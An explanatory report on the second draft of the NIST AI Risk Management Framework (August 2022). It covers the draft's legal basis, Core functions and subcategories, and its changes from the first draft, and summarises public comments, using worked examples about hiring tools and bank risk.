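# The Second Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (August 2022)

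## What is the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, and why was there a second draft?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use artificial intelligence. It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST published the first complete version, AI RMF 1.0, on 26 January 2023. Before that, it released two full drafts for public comment. The initial draft came out on 17 March 2022 and the second, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on 18 August.

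NIST had promised a second draft before anyone commented on the initial one, so the second draft is not a sign that the first went badly. The plan for several rounds dates back to 2021 and stems from an instruction from Congress.

### What Congress asked for

The instruction is part of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The short-title note in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* chapter lists the Act as division E of Public Law 116-283, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021.

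Congress told NIST's director to work with other public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and set a deadline of two years from 1 January 2021. The provision is now in title 15 of the U.S. Code, section 278h-1.

Congress also specified what the framework had to contain. NIST had to provide standards, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI systems, assessing their trustworthiness and mitigating their risks. It also had to establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including a dozen that Congress named, such as explainability, privacy, robustness and bias. The framework had to include case studies of its use, align with international standards where appropriate, and draw on voluntary consensus standards and industry practice. NIST could not require anyone to use a particular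 technology product or service.

The case studies were slow to appear. In the second draft, NIST said that outside contributors might eventually add them to a planned online resource centre.

The two years ended on 1 January 2023, and NIST published AI RMF 1.0 on 26 January. Whether that was late is debatable, because Congress wrote only that the director "shall work to develop" the framework by then.

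### From request for information to version 1.0

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information; responses due 15 September, after an extension from 19 August |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper; comments due 25 January 2022 |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft; comments due 29 April |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft |
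| 29 September 2022 | Deadline for comments on the second draft |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | AI RMF 1.0 |

Most of these dates appear in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a web page that logs the whole process, and the rest appear in the notices NIST issued at each step. The law firm Wiley's article *NIST Is Taking Critical Steps Towards an AI Risk Management Framework* misdates the initial draft to March 2021 instead of March 2022. The caption to the timeline graphic on NIST's page also misdates the request for information, giving January 2021 instead of July.

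NIST (2021) issued a request for information asking the public how a framework might address the full scope of AI risk. It also announced that it would revise the initial draft several times, with more chances for feedback. NIST (2021) held a workshop in October, with one day on the need for a framework, one on measuring trustworthiness and one on structure. NIST (2021) then released a concept paper and, in the notice for it, set early 2023 as the goal for version 1.0.

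In the opening pages of the initial draft, released in March 2022, NIST (2022) explicitly committed to a second draft and a third workshop before publishing version 1.0 in January 2023. In the accompanying press release, NIST said that feedback received by 29 April would go into a second draft "this summer or fall". The second draft came out in August, as planned.

Basic questions were still open at NIST's second workshop. Wiley's report on it, *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), lists among the topics discussed the difficulty of defining "risk" and "AI", and the question of whom the framework was for. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) reported that the second draft had clearer outcomes and a new section on audience. In all, NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more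 than 240 organisations, according to an agency press release that Control Engineering (2023) reprinted.

The final text, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, is report number NIST AI 100-1. NIST's publication record lists it as Tabassi (2023), after Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the agency's AI work.

NIST is now revising that version. A White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above its online copy of the text. NIST's topic page on AI (2017) is now titled *Super intelligence*. The White House ordered federal agencies to adopt that term on 29 September 2026, though legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*.

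### What "voluntary" means

Congress did not require anyone to use the framework and set no penalty for ignoring it. In the second draft, NIST added that the AI RMF is neither a checklist nor a compliance mechanism. An organisation may therefore pick only some of the listed outcomes, and NIST does not offer the result as proof that the organisation has obeyed any law. Later in the draft, NIST repeated the statement but added the words "to be used in isolation". The earlier, unqualified statement makes it hard to read those words as meaning that the framework could serve as a compliance tool alongside others.

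NIST also declined to set a level of risk tolerance, which it defined as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to reach its objectives. It reasoned that tolerance depends on the use, the sector and the law, so it left each organisation to define its own wherever law, regulation or custom had not already done so. It conceded that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts where people have not resolved what level of risk is tolerable.

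One passage comes close to setting a limit. NIST wrote that where severe harm is already happening, negative impacts are imminent, or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the risks are sufficiently mitigated. It gave no threshold for sufficient mitigation, and in the same paragraph it left the organisation to determine which of its risks are highest.

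Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight when lawmakers borrow it. While the second draft was open for comment, the law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment* (2022) that earlier NIST frameworks had served as a basis for state and federal rules, including New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial firms. State legislatures now increasingly point AI developers and deployers to the AI RMF, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum. A company may thus encounter the framework in a state's legal requirements, although NIST itself imposes none.

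### How the framework defines risk

NIST defined risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which may be good or bad. It adapted the wording from ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. For bad consequences, NIST gave a narrower definition, in which risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is.

NIST gave no formula for combining the probability of a harm with its size. The simplest way is to multiply them. In an example invented for this report, a bank screens loan applications with an AI system that has two known faults. Fault A has a 20% chance of causing harm in a given year, which would cost applicants $50,000 in total. Fault B has a 1% chance, and the harm would cost them $2 million.

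- Fault A: 0.20 × $50,000 = $10,000 of expected harm a year
- Fault B: 0.01 × $2,000,000 = $20,000 of expected harm a year

By this measure, the rare fault (B) is twice as large a risk as the common one (A). Which faults a bank repairs depends on its risk tolerance. A bank that accepts up to $15,000 of expected harm per fault will repair B and leave A unrepaired. A stricter bank with a limit of $5,000 will repair both, and either bank could truthfully say it had used the AI RMF.

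Real cases seldom come with such exact figures. NIST counted harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet as well as to organisations, and a lost civil liberty has no obvious price. It also noted that a vendor and its customer may measure risk by different methods, and that laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. A later NIST slide deck, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, defines risk in nearly the same words, so a reader can compare the second draft with the final version without worrying that the term's meaning has changed.

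### Who does the work

NIST wrote the framework for "AI actors", a term it took from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. An AI actor is a person or organisation that plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and design to daily operation. Besides engineers, NIST listed procurement officials, outside vendors, senior executives and boards of directors in an appendix to the second draft. The appendix also includes people affected by a system, though NIST gave them mainly a consultative role.

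Some AI actors carry out test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which NIST wanted throughout the lifecycle. At the design stage, they test the assumptions behind the system. During development, they assess the model. At deployment, they check that the whole system works in its real setting and meets legal and ethical requirements. Once it is running, they monitor it, recalibrate it and look for unforeseen behaviour.

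The framework helps organisations check whether AI systems are trustworthy. The second draft lists seven characteristics of trustworthiness: valid and reliable; safe; fair, with bias managed; secure and resilient; transparent and accountable; explainable and interpretable; and privacy-enhanced. NIST warned that these can conflict and that an organisation has to weigh them for each use. For instance, a system can be secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque.

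### How to read the Core

The Core fills most of the second half of the draft. It consists of tables of outcomes that an organisation should reach. NIST numbered every outcome, so the Core is the easiest part to compare across versions. The second draft divides the Core into four functions, each a broad group of activities, and splits these into 19 categories and then 60 subcategories.

| Function | What an organisation does under it | Categories | Subcategories |
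|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and builds a culture that takes risk seriously | 6 | 15 |
| Map | Establishes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could help or harm | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks that mapping brought to light | 4 | 18 |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, commits resources and acts | 4 | 9 |

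MAP 1.5, one of the shortest subcategories, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined." "MAP" is the function, the 1 refers to its first category, which concerns establishing and understanding the system's context, and the 5 marks the fifth subcategory within it. The wording describes a finished state. NIST did not specify who should determine the tolerances, by what method or at what level, and it referred readers to a companion website, the Playbook, for practical suggestions. NIST sets no risk tolerance itself, but it lists having one among the framework's outcomes.

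Each code gives an outcome's place in the framework. NIST could renumber an outcome between versions or reword it under the same number, so any comparison has to be based on the wording.

Govern applies across the other three functions. Once an organisation has its governance in place, it may take up the rest in any order, though NIST expected most users to begin with Map and go on to Measure or Manage. Suppose an employer is thinking of buying software that ranks job applicants. It decides which executive is responsible for the software as part of Govern. Its staff then carry out Map by writing down what the software is meant to do and which applicants it might treat badly, so that the employer can decide whether to go ahead. If it does, Measure covers testing for bias before launch and at regular intervals after it. Manage covers the response to the test results. The employer might fix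 the fault, share the risk with the vendor, accept it or switch the software off. NIST intended the process to be iterative, so the employer would then repeat the cycle.

### Profiles

Because the framework's sixty general outcomes will not suit every user equally, NIST uses profiles to adapt them. A use case profile applies the functions, categories and subcategories to one kind of use; NIST's examples were hiring and fair housing. A temporal profile describes practice at a point in time. A Current Profile records how an organisation or sector manages AI risk today, and a Target Profile records the outcomes it wants to reach. Comparing the two helps the organisation identify the work it needs to do.

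NIST prescribed no template for profiles and included no finished profile in the second draft, which left the idea rather abstract. For the October 2022 workshop, it scheduled an hour-long session titled "Exactly What Is an AI RMF Profile?" (NIST, 2022). NIST did not release a full-scale example until 26 July 2024, when it published a profile for generative AI. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page lists that profile and an April 2026 concept note for another, on critical infrastructure.

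## What did the second draft change from the first?

Between March and August 2022, NIST kept the framework voluntary and retained its four functions, but rewrote most of the rest. It replaced its scheme for sorting the qualities of a trustworthy system, widened its definition of AI, and raised the number of outcomes in the Core from 44 to 60. Most of the added outcomes concern testing. NIST also dropped or softened some of the initial draft's firmest statements, including an outcome stating that a system's benefits outweigh its risks.

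### Seven characteristics instead of three classes

The first draft sorted twelve qualities into three classes. "Technical characteristics", such as accuracy, were qualities designers could control directly and measure with standard tests. "Socio-technical characteristics", such as safety and privacy, depended on how people used and perceived a system. "Guiding principles" were broader social values: fairness, accountability and transparency.

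The scheme comes from NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, an October 2021 discussion paper that based it on differences in measurement. Software can compute an error rate with little human input, so an engineer can write a maximum error rate into a specification. But experts decide whether a medical device is safe enough, and their answer depends on the field and on what society expects.

NIST did not apply its own classes consistently. The taxonomy paper first gives privacy as an example of a guiding principle and transparency as a socio-technical attribute, then swaps them a few pages later. The initial draft puts transparency in both classes. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, found that the first page listed the principles as accountability, fairness and equity, but the later list had transparency in place of equity.

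More seriously, technical measures need human judgement too. NIST wrote in the initial draft that the right threshold for accuracy is "highly context-dependent". Dadfarnia, a commenter who had worked on evaluating AI in manufacturing, made the converse point that researchers were already automating some socio-technical measurements. Dadfarnia also asked whether the guiding principles carried risks of their own, as accuracy does, or were something else. The classes are not very useful if nobody can say which one a quality belongs in or what follows from putting it there.

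In the second draft, NIST dropped them and gave a single list of seven characteristics.

| Characteristic in the second draft | Qualities from the initial draft | Former class |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Technical |
| Safe | Safety | Socio-technical |
| Fair, with bias managed | Fairness; managing bias | Guiding principle; socio-technical |
| Secure and resilient | Resilience or machine-learning security | Technical |
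| Transparent and accountable | Transparency, accountability | Guiding principle |
| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability, interpretability | Socio-technical |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Socio-technical |

The second draft kept all twelve qualities from the first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, a law firm's comparison, counts the new list among the most significant changes and notes that none of its seven items ranks above the others. The March draft required human judgement in choosing metrics and thresholds only for the socio-technical class, but NIST moved that sentence in August so that it applied to everything on the list.

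Some definitions also changed. In the initial draft, accuracy meant how well a model captures a relationship in its training data, so a model that faithfully learned from bad data could count as accurate. In the second draft, NIST used an international standard's definition of accuracy as closeness to the true values, or to the values people accept as true. The definition of reliability changed from a model consistently giving the same results to a system performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety now expressly covered psychological harm.

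NIST warned about trade-offs in both drafts, but in March it mentioned only those among technical and socio-technical characteristics, not those involving the guiding principles. In August it wrote that "tradeoffs are always involved" and that working on each characteristic separately will not make a system trustworthy. NIST gave no rule for weighing one characteristic against another.

### What counts as AI, and who manages it

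The initial draft defined AI as "algorithmic processes that learn from data in an automated or semi-automated manner". The second draft used a definition adapted from the OECD and an international standard, which describes an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and generates outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence its surroundings.

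The second draft's definition of an AI system no longer requires learning. For example, an employer might use a program that scores job applicants by fixed rules, with five points for a degree and three for each year of experience. The first draft's definition excludes this program because it learns nothing from data, but the new one plausibly includes it because it produces recommendations. A drawback of the broader definition is that much ordinary decision software may also qualify.

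NIST also revised its definition of risk. In March it had defined risk as a measure of negative influence, but a paragraph later it cited standards under which some risks are positive. Dadfarnia pointed out that the two statements were incompatible. The August definition allows for both good and bad consequences.

The second draft arranges its audience by activity, placing AI actors along a lifecycle adapted from the OECD. The initial draft had four groups: "AI system stakeholders", operators and evaluators, external stakeholders, and the general public. The first label was awkward because the other three groups also have a stake in the system. Barrett and colleagues had suggested grouping people by role or activity, so that a company that both builds and operates a system could appear twice.

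The second draft made test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) part of every stage of the AI lifecycle, with TEVV experts involved throughout. The first draft, released in March, showed "Test & Evaluation" as a separate stage between development and deployment, and assigned TEVV to the operators and evaluators.

The second draft may have slightly reduced the role of affected people. In the initial draft, members of all four groups would ideally be "involved or represented in the risk management process". The second draft instead gave end users and affected people a consultative role.

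### From risk thresholds to risk tolerance

The initial draft had a section on risk thresholds, which NIST defined as values that trigger a response, action or escalation. For example, an employer might decide to suspend a hiring tool whenever its error rate passes 5%. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) called the discussion too vague and asked for examples.

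NIST supplied no thresholds and instead rebuilt the section around risk tolerance. The two ideas are related, but a tolerance may be no more than a general attitude, so it doesn't necessarily tell staff when to act, as a threshold does. NIST made a small matching change in the Core, where "Risk tolerances are determined" became "Organizational risk tolerances are determined". This makes clear that the outcome concerns the organisation's tolerance, even where other people bear the harm.

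The same section of the second draft adds a sentence on stopping development and deployment. The initial draft had a passage on unacceptable risk but no such instruction. Tabassi kept the sentence in AI RMF 1.0 with several changes.

| | Initial draft | Second draft | AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | "unacceptable risks" to certain organisations, systems, social domains or demographics | "the highest risk", in "some cases" | "unacceptable negative risk levels" |
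| Circumstances | None listed | Imminent negative impacts, severe harms already occurring, or catastrophic risks | The same three, now introduced by "such as"; the impacts must be "significant" |
| Response | Ask whether to design, develop or deploy the system "at all" | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" | Same as the second draft |
| Condition for resuming | None | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | Risks "sufficiently managed" |

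The second draft is firmer than the first in one respect, because it replaces a question with an instruction. It is also narrower, because it describes a pause after which work may resume, whereas NIST's March draft allowed for the possibility that a system should not be built at all.

"Highest" is relative, because every organisation has a riskiest system, however harmless. Version 1.0 avoids this problem by using "unacceptable" instead, and its "such as" leaves room for circumstances that NIST did not list. But version 1.0 also replaces "mitigated" with "managed", which is looser. The second draft lists mitigation as one response to risk, alongside transferring, sharing, avoiding and accepting it, so an organisation could arguably claim to have managed a risk without reducing it.

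NIST's concept paper of December 2021 contained a passage on catastrophic risks to society, but the initial draft did not. Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to restore it, as did Barrett and colleagues. The second draft, in August, restored the word "catastrophic" but not the passage, which had also mentioned "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems", meaning the effort to make such systems act as people intend.

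### What grew in the Core

NIST moved Govern from last place to first and gave every subcategory a code. The initial draft had numbered only the categories.

| Function | Categories: initial → second | Subcategories: initial → second |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 → 6 | 13 → 15 |
| Map | 4 → 5 | 16 → 18 |
| Measure | 3 → 4 | 7 → 18 |
| Manage | 3 → 4 | 8 → 9 |
| Total | 16 → 19 | 44 → 60 |

The Measure function accounts for eleven of the sixteen extra subcategories. Its new category, on tracking risks over time, expands a single subcategory from the initial draft.

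The other two new categories, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3, concern third parties, such as a vendor that supplies data or a finished system. The March draft covered third parties only under Govern. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) praised NIST for addressing third-party risks in every function. This slightly overstates the coverage, because Measure has no outcome devoted to those risks. An employer that buys a hiring tool has to rely on Measure's general testing outcomes.

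The second draft calls for much more documentation. Some form of the word "document" appears in 30 of its 60 subcategories, up from three of 44 in the initial draft. NIST also removed qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "to the extent practicable" from the tables. An auditor would find the second draft easier to use, since it is easier to check whether a record exists than whether an organisation understands something. However, an organisation can document a decision and the decision can still be bad.

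The second draft added environmental impact to the Core as MEASURE 2.10, under which organisations assess and document the impact and sustainability of training and managing a model. NIST also added the environment and the planet to its list of what AI can harm.

### One line becomes ten: a hiring tool

MEASURE 2, the category on evaluating systems, grew most clearly. The March draft had one subcategory on measuring system qualities. It asked organisations to measure, "qualitatively or quantitatively", accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience, explainability and interpretability, privacy, safety, bias and "other system performance or assurance criteria". The August draft had ten subcategories on the same subject.

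Suppose an employer wants to use a tool that ranks job applicants. It tries the tool on 1,000 past applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. The tool agrees with the recruiters' original decisions in 880 cases, or 88%. It shortlists 150 of the men (25%) and 60 of the women (15%).

Under the initial draft, the employer could report the 88% and the two shortlisting rates, add a few sentences on each of the other qualities, and fairly say it had addressed the line. The second draft gives the employer a longer list of tasks.

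| Subcategory | What the employer might do |
|---|---|
| MEASURE 2.1: test sets, metrics and tools | Record which applications it used and how it scored the tool |
| MEASURE 2.2: human subjects and representative data | Protect anyone who takes part in a trial, and check that the 1,000 applications resemble those it now receives |
| MEASURE 2.3: performance in realistic conditions | Run the tool on current vacancies |
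| MEASURE 2.4: validity and reliability | Show that high-ranked applicants do the job well, and note the kinds of job for which it has no evidence |
| MEASURE 2.5: safety | Show that the tool fails safely, for instance by sending an unreadable CV to a recruiter |
| MEASURE 2.6: computational bias | Compare shortlisting rates regularly and record the gap between 25% and 15% |
| MEASURE 2.7: resilience and security | Check whether applicants can raise their rank with hidden keywords |
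| MEASURE 2.8: explanation and interpretation | Explain the model and tell recruiters what a score means |
| MEASURE 2.9: privacy | Examine what the tool stores or infers about applicants |
| MEASURE 2.10: environmental impact | Estimate the energy used to train and maintain the model |

The numbered list in the August draft makes gaps harder to hide. Under the March draft, a careless employer could skip security and still write a plausible paragraph about measurement, whereas the August list would show a blank beside the entry for security.

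Some of the ten outcomes demand more than others, though. MEASURE 2.4 and 2.5 require the employer to demonstrate that the product is valid, reliable and safe, while MEASURE 2.6 requires only regular evaluation and a record of the results. The employer in the example shortlists women at three-fifths of the rate for men, and it satisfies MEASURE 2.6 once it records this. Any decision to fix or withdraw the tool comes under the Manage function, and NIST did not specify how large a gap between the two rates is acceptable.

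The ten subcategories of MEASURE 2 also do not match the seven trustworthiness characteristics. None covers transparency and accountability, and one covers environmental impact, which is not among the seven. Elsewhere, the draft distinguishes systemic, computational and human bias, but its only evaluation outcome for bias, MEASURE 2.6, is limited to the computational kind. It does not cover recruiters trusting the tool's ranking too readily, which is human bias.

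### What NIST softened or removed

The Map function in the initial March draft included the outcome "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks". This wording closely follows a 2020 executive order on federal agencies' use of AI, which NIST had quoted in its taxonomy paper. The nearest equivalent in the second draft, MAP 5.3, has organisations base their assessments of benefits "versus impacts" on an analysis of impact, magnitude and likelihood. A system whose risks exceed its benefits fails the initial draft's outcome but can meet MAP 5.3 if the organisation has done the analysis.

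The old outcome also said that independent experts should ideally judge whether benefits exceed risks. NIST kept a version of this in MEASURE 1.3, which calls for assessors who did not build the system, but it no longer tied their work to that judgment.

The second draft dropped a remark on fairness. In March, NIST had written that even when a system meets statistical tests of fairness, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". The August section also explains that balanced predictions do not guarantee fairness, but its example is a system that people with disabilities cannot use. Better design can solve that problem, but it cannot remove a harm that comes from the system's existence.

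Two other outcomes changed in the same direction. The initial draft called for processes that empower teams to decide "if and how" to develop and deploy AI. The second draft replaced this with GOVERN 5.2, which is about incorporating stakeholders' comments into a system's design. Under Manage, the question changed from whether AI is "the right tool" for the problem to whether the system should proceed and achieves its intended purpose, which it could do even if AI were the wrong tool.

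In the second draft, NIST still raised the question of whether to build an AI system at all. The explanatory text describes a "go/no-go decision" after Map and makes all AI actors jointly responsible for judging whether AI is appropriate or necessary in a given setting. But these statements are outside the tables, so an organisation that works through the numbered outcomes could easily miss them.

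The second draft made accountability more diffuse. In March, NIST wrote that individual operators and their organisations should be "answerable and held accountable" for outcomes. In August, it wrote that anyone seeking to hold actors accountable should consider the "shared responsibility of all AI actors". NIST also removed the initial draft's statement that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system.

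Finally, as UC Berkeley noticed, the second draft narrowed MEASURE 1.1 and MANAGE 1.3 from all "enumerated" risks to "the most significant risks". However, it also added a duty under MEASURE 1.1 to document any risks the organisation will not measure.

### New material around the Core

The initial draft had an empty third part, reserved for a practice guide. In August, NIST replaced it with a draft of the online Playbook, which covered only Govern and Map. That left 27 of the 60 subcategories without practical suggestions, including all ten in MEASURE 2. NIST planned to release the rest in January 2023.

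For each subcategory it covered, the draft Playbook offered an explanation, suggested actions, advice on transparency and documentation, and references. Under MAP 1.1, for example, it suggested considering a system's intended tasks together with "unanticipated purposes". NIST wrote in its FAQ that users did not have to follow every suggestion or take them in order, and that there would never be a final version. Outsiders could propose additions at any time. Companies could submit only free resources, while non-profits could also submit ones they charged for.

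The initial draft covered profiles in one short paragraph and a note deferring work on them. The second draft distinguished use case profiles from temporal ones.

NIST also added an appendix on how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. It had promised in the initial draft to describe the difference but wrote little about it there. According to the appendix, training data may misrepresent the setting where people use a system, or may go out of date. Changes during training can fundamentally alter a system's performance. Large pre-trained models can develop unexpected properties, which makes their failures harder to predict. Standards for testing AI software also remain underdeveloped.

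The appendix also lists problems that existing security and privacy frameworks fail to handle. These include bias, the use of a model outside the field for which its developers trained it, and attacks specific to machine learning. An attacker may disguise an input so that the model misreads it, copy a model by querying it repeatedly, or work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

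## What did commenters and workshop participants ask for?

NIST posted 76 submissions on the second draft. Industry and civil liberties groups both welcomed the draft's general direction, but they disagreed about how much say affected people should have, what an organisation should compare an AI system with, and what it should do about a risk it cannot measure. Researchers worried about catastrophic harm mostly wanted NIST to keep its additions and extend them to misuse and multi-purpose models.

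### Who wrote in

NIST's web page *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists 76 entries. Around twenty are from named individuals and about a dozen are from trade associations. Companies that commented include Google, Amazon Web Services, Visa and Northrop Grumman. Only a handful of civil liberties groups wrote in. Some comments came from abroad, including one from Karunakaran, Sheppard and colleagues (2022), who work for a New Zealand government institute that provides forensic services to the police.

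The number of entries is a poor guide to how many people held a view. BSA (2022), a software trade association, listed 37 member companies in its letter, and three of them, Microsoft (2022), Intel and Workday, also commented separately. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) used nearly identical sentences in several places, so their letters are not fully independent evidence of what industry thought. NIST also posted comments that missed the 29 September deadline, and the Chamber's letter is dated 30 September.

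### Who gets a say

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2022) objected to the "consultative" role that NIST gave affected people and wanted NIST to treat them as key decision-makers. It argued that if an organisation consults them at only one or two points, the organisation's decisions during deployment will not reflect their views, and people may see the system as unaccountable even if it is transparent.

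In a letter dated 14 October, the Innocence Project (2022), which works to free wrongly convicted people, asked that affected communities have decision-making power when a government uses AI on its own constituents, and a role in switching off systems that have serious consequences for life or liberty. It argued that police forces often buy technology because a federal grant is available, without asking everyone concerned what problem the technology should solve.

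BSA, by contrast, asked NIST to clarify that "external stakeholders" could include an organisation's own staff, as long as they were outside the team that built or deployed the system. It added that the need for outside consultation varies with the level of risk.

BSA's wording would let an employer satisfy GOVERN 5.1, the outcome on collecting outside feedback, by asking its payroll department about a hiring tool. Payroll staff may spot faults, but they are not the people the tool could reject. Matching the amount of consultation to the risk is easier to defend, and the Innocence Project did something similar when it reserved decision-making power for government uses. But NIST left organisations to rank their own risks, so a company that rated its hiring tool as low-risk would also be excusing itself from consulting applicants. The ACLU's proposal would also be difficult to put into practice,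 because the people a hiring tool affects include future applicants, and it is hard to say who could decide on their behalf.

Some organisations also asked NIST to widen its list of AI actors. The ACLU wanted it to include the workers who label training data, often for low pay. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested counting other AI systems as actors, because systems that interact might damage each other or create new safety problems. That risk is worth recording, but "actor" is a poor label for an AI system, because NIST gives AI actors responsibilities and a program cannot be held accountable for its decisions.

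### Explanations and ways to object

The ACLU asked NIST to pair its guidance on explaining AI systems with guidance on contestability and recourse, meaning ways for people to challenge a decision and get it corrected. It said people should be able to correct false information, dispute a decision, or opt out of algorithmic evaluation without penalty. For example, if a hiring tool marks an applicant down for an employment gap that never happened, an explanation may reveal the mistake, but the applicant also needs someone to correct it and reconsider the application.

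Explanations can mislead as well. The ACLU pointed out that the organisation using a system may also write the explanation, and can shape it to suit itself. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, added that many technical tools for explaining models are unreliable. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's output, but changing a single pixel can produce a very different map.

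The Innocence Project wanted the accused in criminal cases to know when AI had been used and to have access to the source code. It also proposed a duty to correct and notify, under which an agency that discovered a fault would have to identify the affected cases, find the cause, correct the errors and tell everyone affected.

ITI and the Chamber wanted NIST to recognise limits on transparency. They warned that transparency takes money and staff time and can harm competitiveness, and the Chamber wanted organisations to disclose only what helps people understand an application's purpose and impact. This position is partly compatible with the ACLU's requests. A rejected applicant mostly needs to see their own data and have somewhere to appeal, and neither requires a company to publish its model. The two sides do conflict over source code in criminal trials, but the burden of disclosure seems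 a weak reason to withhold code from someone who may go to prison.

### Whether to use AI, and compared with what

The ACLU thought the second draft made decisions to stop an AI system sound drastic. It wanted switching a system off to be a routine option, for example when a simpler method works nearly as well. It asked for a record of the alternatives considered throughout a system's life, including those without AI, and for organisations to publish in advance the conditions under which they would abandon a project. It also wanted some of NIST's profiles to describe systems that their owners had abandoned. ITI asked NIST to include retirement in the AI lifecycle, because shutting a system down and deleting its data carries its own risks.

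The ACLU gave the example of software that looks for fraudulent benefit claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that the software prevents $10 million of fraud a year but costs $4 million to run, $3 million to audit, and $5 million in payments to people whose benefits it wrongly stopped. The total cost is $12 million, so the government would save $2 million by not using it, even though it would pay more fraudulent claims.

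Some groups wanted NIST to name uses that organisations should avoid. EPIC, a privacy group, urged NIST in *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022) to denounce emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which infers traits such as sexuality from physical features. It argued that emotion recognition depends on a link between facial expressions and emotions that research has repeatedly disproved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted organisations to stop using any system found to violate civil rights. ITI wanted criteria for judging how risky a use is, but did not want NIST to classify particular uses as high-risk.

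If EPIC is right about the science, an emotion recognition system would already fail MEASURE 2.4, the outcome on validity. But the organisation selling or using the system would normally judge the evidence itself. Naming emotion recognition in the framework would make the problem harder to overlook.

Commenters disagreed most sharply about what AI systems should be compared with. ITI and the Chamber wanted NIST to discuss a "human-baseline approach", in which an organisation compares an AI system with the human process it replaces. ITI argued that manual processes are also full of bias and error, and that leaving them out of the comparison would limit the adoption of AI. The Innocence Project objected to the draft's third category of Map using the "status quo" as the baseline for a system's expected benefits and costs. It argued that current practice in criminal justice may be unconstitutional,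 and wanted NIST to replace "status quo" with "constitutional requirements".

In the earlier hiring example, suppose the recruiters had shortlisted 30% of men and 15% of women, while the tool shortlisted 25% and 15%. The tool's gap is smaller, so it does better than the human baseline on this measure, but the gap is still large. Comparing the tool with the recruiters helps the employer choose between them, but doesn't show that either is acceptable. ITI's own remark about biased manual processes is a good reason not to stop at that comparison.

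### Risks that nobody can measure

ITI asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not make it high or infinite, and that missing data should not justify halting all use or development of a technology. The ACLU argued that a system is not fit for production if proper accounting and accountability for it are infeasible.

ITI is right that an unknown risk isn't necessarily high, but it may not be low either. The bank in the earlier example, which has a limit of $15,000 of expected harm per fault, might find a new fault that could cost applicants $2 million and know only that the chance of this happening in a year is between 0.1% and 10%.

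- Lowest estimate: 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $2,000
- Highest estimate: 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000

The bank's limit lies between the two, so the bank cannot use its risk tolerance to decide. It could run a small trial in which staff check every decision before it reaches a customer. That would be compatible with both positions, since ITI opposed halting all use and development, while the ACLU was talking about systems in production.

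ITI and Eth, who commented as an individual, wanted NIST to emphasize qualitative measurement more. Eth worried that readers would assume measurement meant numbers and neglect any risk that was hard to quantify.

### Catastrophic risk and misuse

EPIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eth and the researchers at UC Berkeley supported the sentence on ceasing development and deployment. The Berkeley group cited a precedent in NIST's guidance on cybersecurity risk, which already includes a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

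The ACLU asked how anyone would decide which risks were highest or lowest. It noted that researchers had identified people in supposedly anonymous DNA databases from details as ordinary as age and state of residence. A dataset that looks low-risk by itself can become dangerous when combined with another. Risk can also depend on location, since a tool that predicts who will need abortion care poses a greater risk to people in states that have outlawed abortion.

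UC Berkeley also asked NIST to have organisations identify "misuse/abuse cases" under Map, and proposed a procedure. A team that includes security staff would list the ways someone could misuse the system, using methods such as red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For each case, the team would note whether the attacker was targeting the system or using it to harm somebody else. It would then add the results to the organisation's risk assessment and repeat the exercise at least once a year.

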